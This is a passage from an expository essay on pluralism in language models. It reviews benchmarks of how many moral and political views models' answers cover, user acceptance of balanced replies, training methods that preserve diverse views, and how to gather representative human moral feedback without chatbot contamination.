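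Researchers have studied Overton pluralism least. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and the real people whose views defined success. They recorded 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism, counting some papers more than once.

### How many views does an answer cover?

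In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let members of the public determine the range of views. They gave 1,208 Americans questions from a pool of 60, of which 15 were political and 45 concerned values, on subjects such as religion, family and work. Participants wrote their own opinions, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective.

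The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. A model's answer covered a view if the group holding it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On gun control, they found six views. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 percent, and one mixed position, held by 5 percent, would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it would raise the score to 0.66.

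Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models had covered it raised the score only to 0.69. Popular views were often missing too. The average weighted score was 0.48, while covering only the most popular view on every question would have scored 0.52.

These scores are less precise than they look. About 60 people answered each question, so about three people judged whether an answer represented a view held by 5 percent. People who share a view can also disagree about whether an answer represents it fairly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released successors to most of them.

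Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the human raters on the political questions. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the resulting rankings of models and the human ranking. But each test replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept those for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. If we rank all eight models by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation is about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by Gemini's scores but seventh by human ratings. A developer who relied on the automatic scores could choose the wrong model.

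Models can also cover fewer views in their answers when they know what the user believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found this by comparing models' answers with the separate claims people made in real discussions. Someone who begins by calling euthanasia murder may therefore hear fewer views than someone who asks a neutral question, although she might benefit more from hearing other views.

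### Do people accept balanced answers?

A developer might worry that users who want a direct answer will reject a balanced one. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion and the death penalty. They adapted questions from Reddit posts and collected ordinary replies from five models. They also told one of the models, GPT-5.4, to write a reply supporting each side and a balanced reply, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

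Participants stated their position on an issue, read one reply and rated how much they approved of the reply. The table shows average approval across the issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
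| Claude Opus 4.6, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Giving readers a balanced reply instead of one that agreed with them therefore lowered approval by only about 0.06 on average. But on abortion, it lowered conservatives' approval by 26 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to readers objecting to the other side being included at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may think the case for abortion doesn't deserve a paragraph. The average across political issues could understate resistance to balance on the moral questions people feel most strongly about.

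Each participant rated only one reply per issue and did not choose between chatbots, so the study doesn't show how many would switch to a chatbot that agreed with them. Some clearly liked directness, including one who praised a reply from xAI's Grok on gun control for stating its answer immediately.

Others found it dehumanizing when a model's reply to a moral problem weighed costs against benefits. A reply can give opponents of abortion as much space as supporters and still present both cases as cost-benefit calculations, which many opponents would never use. This is a problem whenever a model describes a minority's views in its own words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people who hold a view whether the reply represented it, which is a better check than asking another model.

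Participants also complained of false balance more often in the balanced replies than in the ordinary ones. One wrote that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides. False balance could also distort later training data. If every reply gave two views equal space, half of the model-written text would support each view, whatever people thought. If the next training set were half such text and half new human text, a 70/30 split among people would become 60/40 in the training set. A 95/5 split would become 72.5/27.5, making the minority view more than five times as common in the training set as among people.

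To limit false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they warned in 2024 that models struggled with this. Giving each view space in proportion to its support would reflect how common each view is. But a view held by 5 percent of people would get one sentence in a 20-sentence reply, which may be too little to explain why anyone holds it.

Covering more views is not always an improvement either. Stray and colleagues object that the coverage score can only rise as an answer includes more views, even though long answers are harder to read and adding one group's view may lose another group's approval. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that other raters tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and came from seven models, so chance could easily explain it.

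### Recovering variety without retraining

Other methods are meant to recover the variety that post-training removes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), part of the loss occurs because human raters prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences makes typical answers more likely. Verbalized sampling is meant to get around this by prompting the model for several answers with a probability for each. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

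Verbalized sampling may work no better than a simpler request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on a set of simple questions, allowing up to 100 answers to each. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78 percent of the expected answers with GPT-4o and 89 percent with Llama 8B. A plain request for all the answers covered 93 percent with GPT-4o and 92 percent with Llama 8B.

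On a moral question, drawing answers according to a model's stated probabilities could also reproduce the model's bias. If a model assigned 70 percent to support for assisted dying, that number would be the model's own estimate and might not match opinion in any population.

Raising the temperature setting is simpler still. But Rios-Sialer cites evidence that it adds incoherence more than novelty.

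Developers can also undo part of post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of a tuned model's layers (the successive stages in which it processes text) with those of the pretrained model. In three model families, this gave more varied answers than the other methods compared and kept accuracy high, with or without verbalized sampling. The test used open-ended questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the method would recover moral views or only more facts.

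Some developers might prefer to build variety into training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers, and DivPO favours answers that are both good and rare when it selects examples. For moral text, someone would have to decide which rare answers are good. If a rater or another model dismissed an unfamiliar religious argument as poor reasoning, the argument would be discarded even though it was rare.

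A model can also learn to write an Overton-style answer. In Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, separate models representing different communities each comment on a question, and another model merges their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. This is simpler, but the description of every community's view then depends on what one model has learned about it.

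### Training towards a chosen distribution

Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments showed how one-sided tuning narrows a model, also propose a remedy called stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers. During training, another model classifies each answer by perspective. The training rewards good answers while keeping the mix of perspectives close to the target. In their experiments, this method increased the reward on one cultural value and moved the model's answers on another closer to the target mix.

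The method fixes only the shares of the perspectives the developer names. Dierking and colleagues show mathematically that within each perspective, the ideal result is the same as under ordinary reward training. Suppose 30 percent of answers are to oppose assisted dying, and that before training, half of these use religious arguments and half cite the pressure that legalisation could put on disabled people. If raters prefer one argument 55 to 45, strong enough training could raise its share of the opposing answers to 88 percent. The other argument would then fall from 15 percent of all answers to less than 4 percent, even though the verdicts would still split 70/30. A developer could set targets for arguments as well, but would have to list the arguments in advance.

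A correct overall split can also conceal errors about particular groups, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. Suppose half of a population is religious, and 50 percent of religious people and 90 percent of nonreligious people support assisted dying. A model that reversed these figures would be wrong about each group by 40 percentage points, but its answers would still show the correct 70 percent support overall.

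Even a perfect match has a limit, as the earlier 70/30 example of sharpening shows. Suppose sharpening has already moved the split in the training text to 75/25, while people still divide 70/30. Developers then remove all sharpening, so each new model gives every view exactly as often as its training text does. The table shows the majority's share of the training text over later generations.

| | No fresh human text | 10% fresh | 50% fresh |
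|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Generation 1 | 75% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Generation 5 | 75% | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| Generation 10 | 75% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Long run | 75% | 70% | 70% |

In the first column, the narrowing stops but is not reversed, because a faithful model has no record that the split used to be 70/30. Only fresh human text restores that split, and when such text makes up 10 percent of each round, more than a third of the error remains after ten generations.

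A developer could set the target at 70/30 directly, but would first have to learn the right figure from people. If models had already persuaded some of those people, the result of a new survey might be 75/25, and matching it would preserve the models' influence.

### Would a larger number of models help?

A set of models can together represent a range of views that no single model in the set represents. If one chatbot supported assisted dying in 90 percent of its answers and an equally popular one supported it in 50 percent, together they would reproduce a 70/30 split of opinion.

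In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West tested whether spreading training data across more models slows the damage from repeated retraining. They took 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and either gave all of it to one small model or divided it at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies. Each model wrote continuations of its passages. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the models, and retrained them on it. They did this for ten rounds. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages set aside for testing. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

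A single model did best over the first two or three rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best on average in both model families tested. The group of 16 started poorly, because each model had learned from only a sixteenth of the text, but improved later. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, 16 copies did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10 percent of the model-written text with original text in each round narrowed the differences between groups but hardly changed the best number of models.

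Part of the benefit may come from giving each model less text. Once retraining does more harm than good, a model retrained on less text will degrade less. Hodel and West ran further tests and argue that this can't explain the whole effect, because models also learn something from text that other models wrote.

The experiment provides little evidence about moral variety, though. Its models differed mainly in which random part of an encyclopedia they were trained on, and perplexity doesn't measure which moral positions survived. A group of sixteen chatbots would not protect opposition to assisted dying if all of them favoured it.

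How much people use each model also matters. The study measures a group's variety by its effective number of models, giving every model equal weight. Weighted by use, the effective number for four chatbots would be only about two if one wrote 80 percent of all model-written text and the others shared the rest equally. Hodel and West suggest that governments could monitor how similar models are to one another and subsidise specialised ones that serve minority communities. Specialised models would help keep moral discussion varied only if they had different outlooks and people used them.

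### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists two relevant rules from an earlier version, which told models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* adds that models were not to steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting views. OpenAI may have changed the wording since.

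Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on restraint. According to the legal and policy site Lawfare, it calls for Claude to be as reserved as a professional would be on contested political and social questions. Anthropic also wants Claude to show judgement and sensitivity where people are morally uncertain or disagree. The constitution warns against making users' views more alike.

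The OpenAI rules nearly require Overton and steerable pluralism. Anthropic's restraint addresses influence more directly by limiting how often Claude volunteers a verdict that millions of people might adopt. Neither approach alone would keep views in the proportions in which people hold them.

A model can also influence which considerations people think matter most, even when it withholds its verdict. Lawfare criticises the constitution's values as Western and liberal, because they centre on individual privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. Claude could decline to take a side on assisted dying but organise its whole reply around the patient's right to choose, mentioning duties to family or the sanctity of life only as complications.

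The approval ratings in Stray and colleagues' study suggest that the rules have not made the models even-handed in ordinary use. When the models had no special instructions, the liberal side rated GPT-5.4's replies 0.12 higher than the conservative side did, and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.06 higher. GPT-5.4 almost closed this gap when told to give each side a paragraph, so it was evidently able to write replies that the two sides would rate more equally. But unequal approval doesn't prove that a model broke a rule, because one side may object to an accurate answer.

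A company's rules for its own chatbot also don't determine what other businesses do with the model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for mainline, general-access Claude models, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models change the models' style or give them specialised roles. But Maginative reports that the earlier Model Spec barred these businesses from presenting a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, and that businesses that broke OpenAI's policies could lose access. That ban would cover slanted writing assistants like those in the autocomplete experiments, although OpenAI could not rely on users to report the slant, because most of them don't notice it.

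## How can new human moral views be gathered for training?

A developer who wants a model's answers on assisted dying to reflect public opinion first has to find out what people think. Researchers usually ask crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and found that almost all those that tuned large language models relied on crowdworkers. The papers that aimed to align models with human values mostly treated those values as more or less universal. Later projects have asked a wider range of people and better recorded their disagreements.

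### Choosing between answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values in their own words, then held six conversations with language models. Two were about something important to them, two about something controversial where they lived, and two could be about anything. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from "terrible" to "perfect".

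Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see who disagreed with whom. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite of the four. Only one person rated the answers to each prompt, and the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, though *PRISM-X* (2026) later used them to fit models to individual users.

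People can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one, but if all the candidate replies are secular, nobody's choice will reveal this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that when models wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional or religious values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

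For the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers to each prompt. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion split on each. People also explained their reasons for 44 percent of the choices.

The accompanying training experiments used PRISM's prompts and replaced the human raters with a model, so they did not use these choices. Tuning on independently written answers barely moved models towards a chosen set of values. Tuning on the more varied answers made them express those values better than the original model did in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Developers evidently need varied options to learn varied preferences, but the experiments don't show how a model trained on the new human choices would answer moral questions.

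### Asking the public for rules

People can also say directly how a model should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region. After the researchers removed duplicate and unusable proposals, 275 remained.

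Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement failed if fewer than about 72 percent of either group agreed with it.

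Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across the whole political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's rules.

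*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula lets either group block a rule, which partly answers the objection. But blocking a rule doesn't get a minority's own view into the constitution, and a community too small to form a separate voting group can't block anything.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A model applying OpenAI's rules agreed with their rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI changed some rules in response, set other proposals aside, and left disagreement among participants to future research. It did not report training any model directly on the responses.

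*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the participants' criteria for a good answer in a full version and a shortened one, which keeps about four compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list includes one request for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short list includes neither. Under its criteria, a good answer warns of legal risks, challenges the stereotype and mentions the business advantages of women leaders.

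The usual accuracy test would not have revealed this loss, because predictions from the full and short lists matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers on 75 and 76 percent of comparisons, respectively.

### Assemblies and repeated surveys

Voting on short statements gives people little chance to reconsider. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen partly by lottery hear evidence, discuss it over several days and then vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and published its votes and the submissions it received. Such a record shows both which arguments people considered and how they voted. Discussion can make people's opinions more alike, so researchers would need to record members' views before it starts.

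No developer seems to have tuned a model on the record of such an assembly. The 2023 "Alignment Assembly" described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* was closer to a survey, in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe and could add their own. OpenAI agreed in advance to respond to the results.

Repeated surveys are better for tracking change. The World Values Survey has polled national samples since 1981, with questions such as whether abortion and euthanasia are ever justifiable. It records each person's answers on a scale, which shows the spread of opinion as well as the average. But the answers contain no arguments, so a model trained on them would learn how common a view is but not why people hold it. Zhang and colleagues used the survey's two main dimensions of values to design their comparisons, not as training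 data.

### How one reward hides a minority

A careful record of disagreement is of little use if training averages it away. As in the earlier 55/45 example, reward training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. By the same formula, if 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time will give A 98 percent of the time when β, the strength of training, is 10.

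If the goal is to please as many raters as possible, the model does better by always giving A, which satisfies 60 percent of them. Giving A and B in a 60/40 mix, without regard to who is asking, satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The average also doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. The same 60/40 split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from people who all lean slightly towards A. A developer can tell these apart only if the data shows which choices came from the same person.

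Methods that keep groups separate can lead to quite different answers. In the invented example below, a 60 percent majority and a 40 percent minority give scores out of 10 to three replies about assisted dying.

| | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supports legalisation | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| B: opposes legalisation | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| C: proposes a compromise | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

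Training on the average favours A. MaxMin-RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues cite, learns separate rewards for different groups and optimises for the least satisfied one, so it would favour C. A personalised model would give A to the majority and B to the minority. Stance-distribution matching, the remedy Dierking and colleagues proposed, could give everyone a 60/40 mix of A and B.

The fairest method for users may not produce the most varied training data for later models. If a model gave every user a compromise between two views people hold, its text would contain neither. Personalised answers would preserve both views but could make them more rigid. Researchers do not seem to have compared these methods by how much moral variety the next model retains.

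### When the respondent is a chatbot

All these projects assume that people answer for themselves. Estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models vary widely by site and task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers summarising text on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used them. In a mid-2025 survey about drones and privacy, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected 84 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk of using language models, but only 8 percent on Prolific. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, but such a large gap is unlikely to be chance.

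The choice of site could therefore matter more than any later correction. Suppose 40 percent of people condemn eating meat, but 60 percent of chatbot answers do. The measured share would be 41.6 percent if chatbots wrote 8 percent of the answers, and 56.8 percent if they wrote 84 percent.

AI-written survey answers can also make people look more alike. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with model-written ones. According to its abstract, the model-written answers were more uniform and more positive, especially when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. People often express moral disagreement in answers of this kind.

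Simple countermeasures can reduce crowd workers' use of language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked Prolific workers not to use a model and showed them the source text as an image so that they could not copy it. Estimated use fell from 28 to 16 percent. In Xu and Malkin's study, a polite request eliminated suspected use on Prolific, but disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking respondents about AI use. Asking isn't enough by itself, since only 11 of the 31 workers identified by Veselovsky and colleagues' strictest checks admitted using a model.

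Researchers disagree about whether programs that complete surveys with no human involvement are already a serious problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program that can pass one survey can't necessarily maintain a convincing identity on a monitored site. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, and the journal they submitted the reply to rejected it. But their distinction is useful, because a site can verify that a respondent exists without learning whether she wrote her own answers.

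### When the view came from a chatbot

Keystroke records can't detect a model's influence on someone who formed her opinion in conversation with it but wrote every word herself. If the woman who asked a chatbot whether she had wronged her sister later answered a survey on family loyalty, her answer would look entirely human.

Whether a survey should include a respondent whose moral view was influenced by a chatbot depends on what the survey is for. If a developer is choosing rules that will affect her, she should have the same say as anyone else, because an opinion can be hers whatever prompted it. If researchers want to know what people would think without chatbots, her answer is misleading. They should keep it but record how often she uses chatbots and whether she has discussed this question with one. PRISM recorded participants' use of language models, and 84 percent had used one directly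 or through another product by late 2023.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users is only a start, since the two groups probably also differ in age, education and religion. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people before and after they begin using chatbots, or by paying a random half of a group of users to stop for several months. They should also avoid excluding the people least exposed to AI. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials without the filter had produced poor data. The filter was reasonable for writing a chatbot's rules, but it would be a mistake when looking for opinions that chatbots have not influenced.

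A survey can also influence the views it collects. Participants who read four model-written answers before stating their own view may adopt one of those framings, so researchers should ask for their view first.

### Whom to ask, and how much each answer should count

A sample that matches the population can still include too few members of a small group to estimate their views reliably. If a religious community makes up 2 percent of a country, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members, and an estimate of how many support assisted dying could be off by 20 percentage points. Recruiting 200 members and 800 other people would reduce the margin of error to about 7 points. To correct for the extra members, researchers could give each member's answer less weight when calculating the national average. That average would be only as precise as one from a matching sample of about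 830 people, but this is a small loss compared with the improvement in the community's estimate.

The choice of people who give feedback can affect which groups a model suits. Kirk and colleagues simulated having different samples of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited non-white people less well than one chosen by a representative sample. An average over the whole population would have hidden this, because the model suited the population as a whole at least as well.

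Weighting essays to match population shares is right for estimating how common a view is, but less suitable for preserving arguments. A view held by 1 percent of people would account for only two of 200 essays, and a random sample of that size would have a 13 percent chance of missing it. A collection could therefore keep extra essays from small groups and record each view's true share separately.

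Quick ratings are inexpensive to collect and show how opinion divides, but a model needs reasoned arguments to explain a view as its holders would. Requiring essays, however, favours people who write easily and makes it more tempting to use a chatbot. Recorded interviews would suit traditions that teach ethics through speech, provided that the transcripts are not edited with AI. To give better arguments more weight, someone would have to judge them, and could favour the style of reasoning that models have made familiar.

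### Cost, consent and incentives

Collecting moral views is cheap compared with training a model. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500 people before fees and staff costs. Zhang and colleagues' annotators received $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Hourly pay gives people less reason than a fixed fee does to use a chatbot to finish quickly. Assemblies cost far more per person, because members need travel, accommodation and time.

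Consent to take part in research should not automatically count as consent to train commercial models. Someone might tell a researcher about leaving a religion but not want a model to learn from her account, and removing its influence after training is difficult. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Projects could let people be counted in the published percentages while keeping their words out of training. Kirk and colleagues also note that the people whose feedback makes models work rarely share in the profits.

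Developers have some reason to take part. Huang and colleagues' public model did about as well as the standard one on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so using public input need not make a model less capable. Public input may also make the company's rules seem more legitimate. But an open dataset helps competitors as much as the company that paid for it, and simulated raters are cheaper. Collection might therefore need a shared fund or a public body to continue year after year. OpenAI's promise to the 2023 assembly was modest, but it obliged the company to respond to results it did not control.

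### Correcting the loop and detecting change

If an annual project asked 10,000 people to write 500 words each on one of 50 moral questions, it would produce 5 million words a year, a millionth of a training set of 5 trillion words. Adding them to the pretraining data would hardly change the balance of views. They could matter much more in post-training, where Baines and colleagues found that changing 2 percent of the examples reversed most of a model's choices in an invented shipping task. Developers could also use the responses to set the mix of views they train towards, or to check whether a model can still state each argument in a form its supporters recognise.

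Gathering new views would not restore opinions that people had already given up under a model's influence, because a new survey would record the changed views. Regular collection can keep models' views from drifting away from people's, but it can't by itself prevent both from drifting together.

To serve as an early warning, an annual survey of moral views would need large samples and unchanged questions. With 1,000 new respondents a year, a year-to-year change in support has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a shift of one point a year could go unnoticed for several years. With 10,000 respondents, the margin is about 1.4 points. Questioning the same people each time would reduce it further, and surveys from before 2022 would supply a baseline.

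The project should track people's reasons as well as their conclusions, because writing with AI seems to change their reasons more readily. If support for assisted dying stayed at 70 percent while frequent chatbot users increasingly gave the same few reasons for it, and people randomly assigned to stop using chatbots did not, researchers would have good evidence of AI influence before the level of support changed.
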